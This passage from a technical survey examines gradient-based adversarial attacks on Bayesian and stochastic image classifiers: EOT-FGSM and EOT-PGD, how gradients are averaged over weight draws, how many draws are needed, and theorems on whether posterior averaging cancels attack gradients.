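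These weights alone don't determine how much each draw influences the attack, because the gradients g_i also differ in length. In a two-class network, let m_i be the raw score of the true class minus that of the wrong class. Then g_i = −(1 − p_i)∇m_i, so a draw that is confident in the true class has a very short gradient. If changing the image affects m_i about equally in every draw, a draw's influence is proportional to 1 − p_i under expected loss and to p_i(1 − p_i) under the mean prediction.

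| Probability the draw gives to the true class | Influence under expected loss | Influence under mean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Draws that are already wrong contribute most to the expected-loss gradient, while undecided draws, which a small change to the input can still move, contribute most to the mean-prediction gradient. Draws that are extremely confident in the true class contribute little to either. If most draws are like that, even the mean-prediction gradient may be a poor guide for the attacker.

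### How a higher expected loss can mean a failed attack

Two classes and two draws of the network are enough to show the problem. Suppose the attacker can choose between two perturbations within the budget. One fools a single draw completely and leaves the other unchanged, while the second perturbation lowers the true class's probability to slightly below 0.5 in both draws.

| True-class probabilities of the two draws | Expected loss | Mean prediction | Loss of the mean prediction | Network's answer |
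|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.65 | Correct |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises the expected loss would choose the perturbation in the top row, which fails, while one who maximises the loss of the mean prediction would choose the one in the bottom row, which succeeds. The expected loss is higher in the top row because −log p has no upper limit. Lowering the fooled draw's probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 would add another 2.3 to the expected loss but would lower the mean prediction only from 0.52 to about 0.495, which is just enough to change the answer for this pair of draws. If the confident draw had been at 0.9999 and a third draw had agreed with it, lowering the fooled draw's probability further could not have changed the answer.

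The general reason is Jensen's inequality. Because −log is a convex function, the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the average:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \big(-\log p_i\big) \;\ge\; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

The attacker wants the right-hand side to be large, and raising the left-hand side does not guarantee that.

A targeted attack reverses this, because the attacker wants the loss of the chosen wrong class to be small. The expected loss is an upper bound on the loss of the mean prediction, so reducing it pushes the mean prediction towards the attacker's class. The draws that resist the attack have the largest losses, so they influence it most. Averaging log-probabilities therefore suited the turtle, which had to look like a rifle from every viewpoint. The same average causes problems in an untargeted attack, which only tries to get the true class wrong. Most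 tests of Bayesian networks use untargeted attacks.

### When the choice of average makes no difference

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, note that the two gradients are identical if the loss is a linear function of the prediction. Their example is the margin loss for a fixed wrong class c, which is that class's output minus the output for the true class. Written with probabilities, where p_{c,i} is the probability that draw i gives to class c,

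$$\nabla_x\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_{c,i} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \nabla_x\big(p_{c,i} - p_i\big)$$

because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. This does not work for the cross-entropy, which takes a logarithm in between.

An attack can fool every draw and still leave the average prediction correct if the draws favour different wrong classes. Suppose there are three classes, and the first is the true one. One draw gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and another gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both draws are wrong, but their mean is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which is right. An attacker who targeted each draw's most likely wrong class separately would count two successes. To make the average prediction wrong, the attacker has to push the draws towards the same wrong class, or at least make them split their probability less evenly between the wrong classes.

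This also shows a limit of the mean-prediction cross-entropy. With two classes, an average probability below 0.5 for the true class is always an error. With ten classes, an average below 0.1 guarantees an error and one above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer, but between these values the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. A margin loss on the mean prediction measures the gap between the true class and the most probable other class.

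Even for a loss that isn't linear, the expected loss and the loss of the mean are close when the draws nearly agree. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses a standard lemma that makes this precise. If Z is the random prediction and β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss ℓ can change, then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z)] - \ell(\mathbb{E}[Z])\,\Big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]\|_2^2\big]$$

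The right-hand side is half of β times the variance of the prediction. For a linear loss β is zero, so the gap is zero. For −log p, the slope changes at a rate of 1/p², which grows without bound as p approaches zero. If two draws give the true class 0.4 and 0.5, β is at most 6.25 between these values, and the lemma limits the gap to 0.008; the actual gap is 0.006. For draws of 0.99 and 0.05, the lemma limits the gap only to about 44, while the actual gap is 0.85. The lemma therefore provides no useful guarantee when the draws differ sharply, which is when the choice of average can decide whether the attack succeeds.

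This suggests that the choice between the two gradients affects PGD more than FGSM. On a clean image that the network classifies confidently, nearly every draw gives the true class a probability close to 1, so the weights p_i/Σp_j are almost equal and the two gradients almost coincide. FGSM computes its only gradient at the clean image, while PGD computes most of its gradients later, when some draws misclassify the perturbed image and others don't.

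### Which average researchers have attacked

Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the mean prediction, at least when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is. They argue that an evaluator should always use the strongest suitable attack, and that averaging the draws' gradients gives a weaker one. They also define robust accuracy by the mean prediction, so their attack targets the quantity they measure.

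Others have used the expected-loss gradient. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) argues that an attack on the defence of Liu and colleagues, an adversarially trained Bayesian network, must account for the network's randomness. It proposes "averaged PGD", which averages the network's gradients over several random vectors. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) and its successor, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), make the main theoretical case for robustness, and the later paper states its results for the expected-loss gradient. Feng and colleagues examined the public code for the experiments in both papers and found that it also averaged gradients. They found that the attack in the code for another defence, by Zhang and colleagues, instead used the gradient of a single randomly selected network.

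It's hard to tell how much the choice of average contributed to the robustness these studies reported. Feng and colleagues corrected the averaging and also fixed numerical errors that had made many of the gradients vanish, so their new results don't show the effect of the averaging alone. Jensen's inequality and the two-draw example show that the expected-loss attack can fail, but not how often it does.

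Even the weaker average can expose much of a network's vulnerability. In *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021) randomly scaled some internal values of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The resulting network is not fully Bayesian, but it also averages the predictions of many random versions of itself. They trained it on adversarial images and attacked it on ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 2/255, first with ordinary PGD and then with the expected-loss gradient over 5 noise samples.

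| Network (both adversarially trained) | Robust accuracy, ordinary PGD (%) | Robust accuracy, expected-loss PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 42.33 | 42.33 |
| With the strongest noise, 50 predictions averaged | 49.32 | 39.58 |

The noise seemed to add seven percentage points of robustness under ordinary PGD, but the noisy network did worse than the one without noise under EOT. Popovic and colleagues concede that neither their method nor the rival noise defence they tested was significantly better than the ordinary network under EOT. They did not try attacking the mean of the predictions, which might have lowered robustness further.

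A paper that reports only "an EOT attack with 30 samples" omits a detail the reader needs, because "EOT" can refer to either of two averages. The 2017 objective averages log-probabilities, which corresponds to the expected loss. In *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018), Athalye and colleagues write the average as E[f(t(x))], where f is the classifier's vector of probabilities. An attacker who lowers the average probability of the true class follows −∇p̄, where p̄ is the mean of the p_i. The mean-prediction gradient, −∇p̄/p̄, points in the same direction, so the 2018 formula, read literally, describes the attack that Feng and colleagues recommend.

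### EOT-FGSM and EOT-PGD as algorithms

Both algorithms below attack the mean prediction with M draws per step. Replacing the weighted average of the gradients with an unweighted average makes them attack the expected loss instead.

EOT-FGSM takes a single step from the original image x:

1. Sample M sets of weights from the posterior.
2. Run x through the M networks, and record the probability p_i that each gives to the true class.
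3. Compute the gradient g_i of each network's loss with respect to the image.
4. Combine the gradients into g = Σ p_i g_i / Σ p_i.
5. Take one step of full size. For l-infinity, x′ = x + ε sign(g). For l2, x′ = x + ε g/‖g‖₂.
6. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Sample new weights and classify x′ by the mean prediction.

EOT-PGD repeats the averaging at every step, with a step size α and K steps:

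1. Start at a random point in the ball of radius ε around x, clipped to valid pixel values.
2. Sample M new sets of weights from the posterior.
3. At the current image, compute p_i and g_i for each of the M networks.
4. Combine the gradients into g = Σ p_i g_i / Σ p_i.
5. Take a small step. For l-infinity, add α sign(g). For l2, add α g/‖g‖₂.
6. Project the result back onto the ball around x, with the same formula for each norm as in ordinary PGD.
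7. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until K steps are complete.
9. Sample new weights and classify the final image by the mean prediction.

The attacker has to average the gradients before taking the sign. Suppose five equally weighted draws have gradients of +10, −1, −1, −1 and −1 for some pixel value. Their average is +1.2, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. Averaging the signs instead gives −0.6, which would darken it. For the same reason, an l2 attacker should average the gradients before scaling the result to the right length.

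The final classification uses new weights because a perturbation that fools only the M networks it was built on has overfitted, as the early attacks on random resizing did. If the model predicts with a fixed set of stored HMC draws, the attacker can use that set in step 2.

Software can also compute the mean-prediction gradient by differentiating −log p̄ directly, but this usually means keeping the intermediate values of all M networks in memory. Processing the draws one at a time and summing p_i g_i gives the same direction with the memory of a single network. If every draw is badly fooled, the p_i can become too small for the computer to represent, so it is safer to calculate the weights from log probabilities. The direct method also requires taking a plain logarithm of p̄. Standard cross-entropy routines take raw scores and turn them into probabilities with a function called softmax, which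 the network has already applied, so using one here would apply softmax twice. Feng and colleagues found this doubled softmax in the code of every earlier study they examined.

EOT multiplies the computation in each step by the number of draws. With 40 steps and 30 draws, EOT-PGD needs 40 × 30 = 1,200 gradient computations per image, compared with 40 for ordinary PGD and 30 for EOT-FGSM. Attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images once takes 12 million gradient computations, and 20 restarts would raise that to 240 million. The 30 gradients within a step can be computed in parallel, but the 40 steps must run in sequence. Uchendu and colleagues, who used these settings, report that EOT-PGD took about 10 days on CIFAR-10 and 53 days on the larger aircraft photographs. With the 10 draws per step that Feng and colleagues used, 40 steps need only 400 gradient computations per image.

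## Why one weight draw is not enough, and how many are

### The argument for averaging

The case for averaging over weight draws when testing a Bayesian network has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network's answer is the class with the highest mean prediction.
2. The gradient of a single draw can point away from the direction that changes the mean prediction.
3. A white-box attacker can average over many draws.
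4. An attack that follows one draw may therefore fail only because its gradient was noisy, and the evaluator cannot credit that failure to the network.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, studied a defence that runs each image through a long random clean-up process before classifying it. Each run is random, but the average output over all possible runs is a fixed function of the image, so they conclude that a fair test has to attack that average. The exact mean prediction of a Bayesian network is likewise a fixed function of the image. If a system instead answers from a single weight draw, the relevant measure is the share of draws that the altered image fools. Averaging still helps the attacker, because the perturbation has to work on draws the attacker has not seen.

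Suppose three equally weighted draws have loss gradients of (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, −3) for two pixel values. Their average is (1, 0), so the attacker should brighten the first pixel and can ignore the second. An attacker who sampled only the second draw would darken the first pixel and make the image easier to classify.

It does not follow from this argument that Bayesian networks are vulnerable, or that averaging always matters. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* describes a randomised classifier on which an attack with averaged gradients was no stronger than ordinary PGD. If the draws' gradients agree, one draw is enough, but the evaluator only learns this by running the averaged attack as well.

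### Does PGD already average over its run?

PGD usually samples new weights at every step, so a 40-step attack with one draw per step uses 40 draws. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, suggest that 10-step PGD with one draw per step can be thought of as sampling 10 times. If that were right, averaging within each step would mostly waste computation.

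Under the l-infinity norm, PGD takes the sign of each gradient before adding up the steps, which is a problem when gradients vary between weight draws. If the gradient for a pixel value has a standard deviation across draws ten times its mean, a single draw has the correct sign only 54% of the time (assuming a Gaussian distribution), and most of the steps cancel. The table below gives the pixel's average movement in the right direction for a budget of 0.3 and PGD steps of 0.01, starting from the original image. It assumes the gradient distribution stays the same throughout the attack.

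| Attack | Gradient computations | Average movement in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 draw per step | 40 | 0.03 |
| FGSM, 40 draws averaged | 40 | 0.14 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 10 draws per step | 400 | 0.10 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 100 draws per step | 4,000 | 0.26 |

With the same 40 gradients, FGSM moves the pixel more than four times as far in the right direction, because it averages the gradients before taking the sign. Larger PGD steps would move the pixel further on average but make its final position noisier. The comparison favors FGSM in one respect, because on a real network the gradient changes as the input moves, and only PGD can adjust to that change.

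The results of Däubener and colleagues are more consistent with this calculation than with their own suggestion. One of their single-step attacks was about as strong as FGSM with 5 averaged draws on MNIST and 7 on FashionMNIST. The same attack was stronger than 10-step PGD with one draw per step. So using ten draws one at a time in PGD seems to have been less effective than averaging five to seven draws in a single step.

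Averaging also strengthens attacks in longer runs. When Däubener and Fischer ran PGD for 100 steps with a new network at each step, averaging several draws per step still made the attack stronger. Averaging also made the attack on Popovic and colleagues' noisy vision transformers much stronger. A long run does partly make up for using a single draw per step, and Däubener and Fischer acknowledge that iterative attacks may need only a few draws per step.

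### A geometric condition for failure

Däubener and Fischer explain what determines whether an attack works when the attacker and the defender use different draws. The attacker builds a perturbation δ from one set of draws, and the defender classifies x + δ with another. Let f_c be the score for class c, averaged over the defender's draws, and define the margin of the true class y over a wrong class c as

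$$h_c(x) = f_y(x) - f_c(x)$$

The answer stays correct as long as every margin is positive. The fastest way to reduce h_c is to move along −∇h_c. Let α_c be the angle between that direction and the attacker's δ. If the scores are linear functions of the image, then

$$h_c(x+\delta) = h_c(x) - \|\nabla h_c(x)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\alpha_c$$

Their Theorem 4.1 follows from this equation. If both sets of draws classify the clean image correctly, the defender's answer stays correct after the attack if and only if

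$$\|\delta\|_2 < \min_{c \ne y} \tilde r_c, \qquad \tilde r_c = \begin{cases} \dfrac{h_c(x)}{\|\nabla h_c(x)\|_2\,\cos\alpha_c} & \text{if } \cos\alpha_c > 0 \\[2mm] \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

r̃_c is the distance to the boundary with class c in the direction the attacker chose, and the attack fails if δ is shorter than all of these distances. With a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 2, a perfectly aimed attack needs a perturbation of length 0.3. If the cosine is 0.5, it needs 0.6, and if the cosine is 0.2, it needs 1.5. If the angle is 90 degrees or more, no perturbation in that direction reaches the boundary.

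A large margin and a short gradient protect an ordinary network too. The angle is the part that comes from the randomness.

Real networks are not linear, so Däubener and Fischer also prove a version of the condition for scores whose gradients change at a rate of at most L. This version adds L‖δ‖₂/2 to the denominator. Meeting it guarantees robustness, but an image that doesn't meet it may still be robust. They compared both conditions with the measured accuracy of a Bayesian network on 100 FashionMNIST images, using attacks with 10 draws. The linear condition predicted accuracy well for small perturbations. The guaranteed version was too strict to be much use, and the share of images that met it approached zero as the perturbations grew.

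### How averaging improves the aim

Suppose the draws' gradients have a mean of μ and a total variance of V, which is the sum of the variances over all pixel values. Averaging S independent draws leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the total variance to V/S. The averaged gradient therefore has a typical length of √(‖μ‖² + V/S), and only the part along μ is useful. When the noise is spread over many pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the averaged gradient and μ is roughly

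$$\text{alignment} \approx \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|_2^2 + V/S}}$$

Däubener and Fischer conjectured that the expected angle grows with the variance and shrinks as the mean vector gets longer. They did not find an exact formula for it, but simulations with pairs of random 1,000-dimensional vectors were consistent with the conjecture.

The first row of the next table uses a mean gradient of length 1 and a total variance of 25. The other two rows are rough estimates from the average gradient lengths and standard deviations that Däubener and Fischer report for two FashionMNIST networks. One is a Bayesian network trained by variational inference. The other, which they call an infinite mixture, also has a Gaussian distribution over its weights, but it is trained to make the averaged prediction accurate, and its draws differ more from one another.

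| Gradients | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (length 1, variance 25) | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Bayesian network | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Infinite mixture | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

For an l2 attack of fixed length, the effect on a linear score is proportional to the alignment. In the first row, a one-draw attack has only a fifth of the effect of an attack along the mean gradient, and going from 10 draws to 100 still increases the effect by about two thirds. The Bayesian network needs far fewer draws, although the two real networks have the same architecture and almost the same average gradient length.

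### What happened when the number of draws changed

Däubener and Fischer tested these two networks on FashionMNIST, along with two networks that add random noise to their input. On CIFAR-10 they used two wide ResNets with MC dropout, which switched off units with a probability of 0.3 or 0.6. Most of their attacks took a single step under the l2 norm. They used between 1 and 100 draws to build the attack, or up to 1,000 for some networks, and 100 draws to make the final prediction.

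More attack draws lowered the accuracy of every network, but accuracy levelled off after far fewer draws for some networks than for others. The Bayesian network's accuracy changed very little between 100 and 1,000 draws, as expected from the alignment table. The accuracy of the ResNet with 0.3 dropout changed little beyond 5 draws.

A separate test on CIFAR-100 used an adversarially trained network with a Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights of its last layer. Robust accuracy was 48.0% when the attack used 1 weight draw, 45.0% with 5 and 43.9% with 10. The average cosine between the attack and the defender's gradient rose from 0.20 to 0.27. So even with randomness in only one layer, a one-draw attack overstated robustness by at least four percentage points.

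Changing the number of draws used for the prediction had much less effect. All the attacks in this table used 100 draws, with l2 budgets of 1.5 on FashionMNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean accuracy, 1 prediction draw (%) | Clean accuracy, 100 draws (%) | Robust accuracy, 1 prediction draw (%) | Robust accuracy, 100 draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 83.03 | 85.21 | 35.76 | 36.50 |
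| Infinite mixture | 79.15 | 85.72 | 44.67 | 47.96 |
| ResNet, dropout 0.3 | 92.08 | 92.74 | 42.64 | 42.82 |
| ResNet, dropout 0.6 | 92.68 | 93.69 | 47.18 | 47.02 |

The infinite mixture is the exception, but its clean accuracy also rose by more than six points, so it may simply have become a better classifier. A defender who uses fewer draws to make predictions harder for the attacker to anticipate gains nothing in these tests and loses some clean accuracy.

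The budgets were small. An l2 budget of 0.3 on CIFAR-10, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 1.4 brightness levels out of 255, far below the usual l-infinity budget of 8. An accuracy of 47% after one step at that budget is not evidence of strong robustness.

### Does the defender's randomness give lasting protection?

Däubener and Fischer claim that an attacker can reduce the defender's advantage from randomness by taking more draws, but can never remove it. Even with infinitely many attack draws, the defender's own draws remain random, so the angle between the perturbation δ and the defender's gradient stays above zero. They suggest this may be why one earlier defence with random noise stayed more accurate than its deterministic counterpart however many steps the attack took.

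The angle persists, but it is a poor measure of protection by itself. The theorem multiplies its cosine by the length of the defender's gradient, and randomness makes that gradient longer. The same illustration, with a mean gradient of length 1 and a total variance of 25, shows this when the attacker has infinitely many draws.

| Prediction draws | Typical length of the defender's gradient | Typical cosine | Product |
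|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1 |

The product determines how much the attack lowers the margin, and on average it equals the length of the mean gradient, however many draws the defender uses. Däubener and Fischer use this cancellation to explain why the number of prediction draws hardly affects robustness. The cancellation also means that the defender's randomness does not weaken the attack on average. The randomness prevents errors on some images that the attack would otherwise have pushed just over the boundary, and causes errors on others that would have stayed just inside.

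The defender is protected only relative to an attacker who knows the defender's draws in advance. Such an attacker could follow the defender's actual gradient, which would be about five times as effective as attacking without that knowledge when the defender uses a single draw. With 100 draws the advantage would be only 12%, and it disappears as the defender averages more draws.

The experiments do not support the stronger claim. Cosines stayed below 1 even with many attack draws, but Däubener and Fischer note that a cosine of exactly 1 also requires the attacker to use the margin loss. Most of their attacks used cross-entropy, so some misalignment would have remained even without randomness. They confirmed with 100-step PGD that accuracy falls further and that the more variable networks remain more accurate, but they varied the number of prediction draws only against the single-step attack.

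Greater variance may not fully explain that lead either, because part of the infinite mixture's apparent robustness came from the choice of loss. The mixture often gave predictions so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanished. When Däubener and Fischer attacked the averaged raw scores instead, the attack on the mixture became stronger, while the attack on the Bayesian network did not.

### How many draws are enough

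Rearranging the alignment formula gives the number of draws needed to reach a chosen alignment a:

$$S \approx \frac{V}{\|\mu\|_2^2}\cdot\frac{a^2}{1-a^2}$$

For an alignment of 0.9, the second factor is about 4.3. The illustration then needs about 107 draws, the infinite mixture about 120 and the Bayesian network about 12. The 10 draws per step that Feng and colleagues used would be nearly enough for the Bayesian network even in a single step, but far too few for the other two. These estimates are for the clean image. An evaluator using PGD should recheck them at perturbed images, where the draws may disagree more.

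The number of draws needed also varies across published tests of other random defences. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain beyond 10 draws per step. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which transfers attacks from one defence to another, 5 draws were substantially better than 1, and 10 added little more. However, *DRIFT* (2025) describes a stochastic defence on which PGD kept improving up to 20 draws, the largest number tested. Going from 10 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.06 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by 6.34 points at 8/255, so a study that stopped at 10 would have missed a substantial weakness at the larger budget.

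The practical way to choose the number of draws is to keep doubling it until robust accuracy stops falling at the largest budget in the study. A plateau at a small budget is weak evidence that the same number of draws is enough at a larger one.

Checking whether an attack succeeded can require more draws than building it. Hill and colleagues found many images whose predicted class varied when they averaged about 10 random runs but was consistently correct with about 150. Attackers typically use 10 to 30 draws, and if they judge success with the same number, they can mistake random errors for adversarial ones. This is compatible with the finding that the number of prediction draws hardly affects overall robust accuracy, because images wrongly counted as misclassified can offset images wrongly counted as correct across a test set, even though predictions for individual images remain uncertain.

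### Getting more from each gradient

The fastest shortcut is to skip sampling altogether. Däubener and colleagues set every weight to its posterior mean, which gives one ordinary network, and attacked that network with FGSM. The resulting images also fooled the Bayesian network. This single-step attack matched FGSM with 5 draws on MNIST and with 7 on FashionMNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 for FGSM with 5 draws and 8,507 for 10-step PGD with 15 draws per step.

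On MNIST, the mean-weight gradient matched the sign of a gradient averaged over 100 draws in about 70% of entries. Gradients averaged over 1, 5 or 10 draws matched its sign in fewer entries than the mean-weight gradient did.

PGD with 5 or more draws per step was stronger than the shortcut, and running PGD on the mean-weight network made the attack worse because the perturbation overfitted to that one network. Däubener and colleagues tested only small mean-field networks, whose draws all scatter around one centre. HMC draws may come from separate regions of weight space, and the average of their weights could be a poor classifier that has little in common with any of them. The shortcut is useful for quick comparisons during development, which is mainly what its inventors recommend it for, but it can't support a final claim of robustness.

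Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tried to make better use of noisy gradients instead. They attacked a classifier that averages its predictions over many randomly transformed copies of an image. For a smooth, convex problem, the error of a stochastic gradient method after T steps is of order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

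where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. The noise term shrinks so slowly that halving it takes four times as many steps. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by reducing σ directly.

Their attack makes three changes to the usual expected-loss version of EOT:

- It averages the raw scores over the draws and maximises the gap between the highest wrong score and the true one. This had the lowest gradient variance of the losses they compared.
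- It halves the part of the gradient that passes through the main blocks of a ResNet, which gives more weight to the shortcuts. Gradients through the shortcuts tend to transfer better between networks.
- It adds momentum, which carries gradients from earlier steps forward into the current one. The attack combines several momentum terms that forget the past at different rates.

They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255.

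| Attack on the random-transformation defence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 89.04 |
| Expected-loss EOT | 70.79 |
| New loss and ResNet change, no momentum | 51 |
| Momentum only | 23 |
| All three changes | 6.34 |

A standard EOT attack had therefore made an almost defenceless classifier look fairly robust. Momentum had the largest effect of any single change. It averages gradients over the run before taking each step, which is what defenders of one-draw PGD hope for. Even with lower variance, the full attack took a lot of computation, needing more than a thousand steps before accuracy began to level off.

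The improvement on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, from 33.83% to 29.91%. A Bayesian network might not collapse in the same way, because random weights and random image transformations can produce very different amounts of gradient noise. Averaging raw scores also differs from the mean prediction, which averages probabilities, and Däubener and Fischer warn that this can distort a Bayesian network's gradients. Momentum carries over more easily because it works with any loss.

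### Noisy networks in recent work

Users still have to select averaging themselves. The attack library *Torchattacks* (2020) offers it as a separate attack, EOTPGD, where the user sets the number of sampled networks. The library's ordinary PGD uses one draw per step.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) does not mention averaging over noise draws in its attacks. The researchers added Gaussian noise to one layer of a small FashionMNIST network. The noise was either unstructured or strongest in the directions in which attacks change that layer's values. They used standard attacks from another library, with a budget of 0.16.

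| Attack | No noise (%) | Unstructured noise (%) | Structured noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step gradient attack | 16 | 35 | 50 |
| PGD | 0 | 9 | 35 |
| Auto-PGD | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Square, which uses no gradients | 6 | 59 | 75 |

Preble and colleagues argue that training with structured noise moves the decision boundary further from the data. This could well be true, but noisier gradients would produce the same pattern. Although they matched the total amount of noise in the layer, noise in the directions that matter to an attack could still disturb the attacker's gradient more. The weak result for Square does not rule this out, because Square keeps a random change only if the loss appears to improve, and noise makes that comparison unreliable. Repeating the PGD attacks with the gradient averaged over 10, 20 and 40 noise draws would help separate the two explanations. If the boundary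 really has moved, most of the 35% should remain.

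## Whether Bayesian averaging cancels the attack gradient

An attacker averages gradients over draws to find a direction they share. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that in an ideal Bayesian network the draws' gradients cancel exactly, leaving no shared direction. The same six researchers, with Bortolussi as first author, revised the argument in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. If they are right, FGSM and PGD should fail against such a network however many draws the attacker uses.

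### The 2020 theorem

The theorem is about the data manifold, the set of images that the source of the data can produce. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, but most combinations look like static, and those that look like handwritten digits form a much thinner set. Some small changes to a digit, such as slightly thickening a stroke, produce another plausible digit. Most changes, such as adding a grey dot in a corner where nobody writes, lead off the manifold.

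According to Carbone and colleagues, at almost every point x on the manifold

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0$$

They assume an infinitely wide and fully trained network, unlimited training data, an uninformative prior, draws from the true posterior, and a manifold that is smooth almost everywhere. The proof has four steps:

1. With unlimited width and data, every draw reaches zero loss on the whole manifold. The loss is constant there, so its gradient has no component along the manifold.
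2. Any gradient that remains must point straight off the manifold. This is the part an attacker can use.
3. For every network with an off-manifold gradient v, there is another that computes the same function on the manifold but has the gradient −v. To construct it, they add a smooth function that is zero on the manifold and tilts the output the other way beside it.
4. Both networks fit the data equally well and the prior favours neither, so they have the same posterior density and their gradients cancel.

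Suppose each input has two values and the network's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If x₂ is zero in every training example, the data contain no information about w₂, so its posterior is the same as its prior, a Gaussian centred on zero. Draws with w₂ = 0.8 and w₂ = −0.8 fit the data equally well. Changing x₂ could fool either draw alone, but it raises one score by as much as it lowers the other, so their average doesn't change.

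Step 4 has a gap. If ten networks have the gradient v and one has −v, each of the ten has an opposite partner, but the average is not zero. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the weights with a given gradient must have the same total probability as the weights with the opposite gradient, and they describe the 2020 result as a conjecture that the later paper proves.

### The later proof

The new proof uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. A Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights turns into a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. After training, the average score for an image x is a weighted sum over the training images:

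$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid D] = \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i)$$

The kernel K measures how similar two images are, and the weights a_i do not depend on x. In the simplest case, K is a function g of the dot product x·x_i. The slope of the average score in a direction v is then

$$\sum_i a_i\,g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i)$$

If the manifold is a linear subspace (a flat set that passes through zero) and v is perpendicular to it, then v·x_i is zero for every training image, so the sum is zero. The kernel of a wide fully connected network also depends on the length of x, which adds a term proportional to v·x. This term is also zero because x lies in the same subspace.

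| | 2020 theorem | Later theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Infinitely wide, fully trained | Infinitely wide |
| Training data | Unlimited | Any amount |
| Prior | Uninformative | Independent Gaussians |
| Data manifold | Smooth almost everywhere | Linear subspace |
| Posterior | Exact | Exact |
| What averages to zero | The whole gradient of the loss | The off-manifold part of the output's gradient |

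The later theorem doesn't require unlimited data, but it assumes a flat manifold and guarantees less protection. With limited data, the averaged gradient can still point along the manifold towards images on which the network does worse, and an attacker can follow it.

### Which gradient vanishes

The 2020 theorem concerns the expected-loss gradient. In the theorem's ideal limit, this gradient equals the mean-prediction gradient, because all the posterior draws agree on the data manifold and so get equal weight in both averages.

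Stating the result for the loss is a problem, though, because cross-entropy cannot go below zero. Any point where it is zero is therefore a minimum, where a smooth loss has zero gradient. Every draw's loss gradient would then be zero by itself, leaving nothing to cancel, and the same would be true of an ordinary network with zero loss. The cancellation only matters if the true label is uncertain, so that the network gives it a probability below 1, or if the theorem is about the network's output instead of its loss.

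The later theorem is about the output, which avoids this problem but leaves another. Both of the attacker's gradients are averages of the draws' score gradients, weighted by a factor that depends on each draw's confidence. If confidence and score gradient were correlated across draws, these averages could be non-zero even though the plain average is zero.

For a fully connected network and data on a flat manifold, a symmetry argument shows that posterior averaging removes the off-manifold part of both attack gradients, at any network width. Let R be the reflection that leaves the manifold in place and reverses every direction perpendicular to it. If the first layer multiplies the image by a matrix W, replace W with WR. The reflected network makes the same prediction on every training image because R does not move those images. If the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors with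 mean zero and equal variance, the two networks are also equally probable under the prior, so they have the same posterior density. On the manifold, they give the true class the same probability but have opposite off-manifold gradients, which cancel in the average.

### How far real networks meet the conditions

Bortolussi and colleagues measured the off-manifold gradient on a small synthetic problem where they knew the manifold. They trained networks with one hidden layer and averaged the results over 70 points. "Noise" in the table is the amount of random error the model assumes in the data.

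| Hidden units | Ordinary network | HMC, noise 0.1 | HMC, noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.434 | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| 64 | 0.261 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
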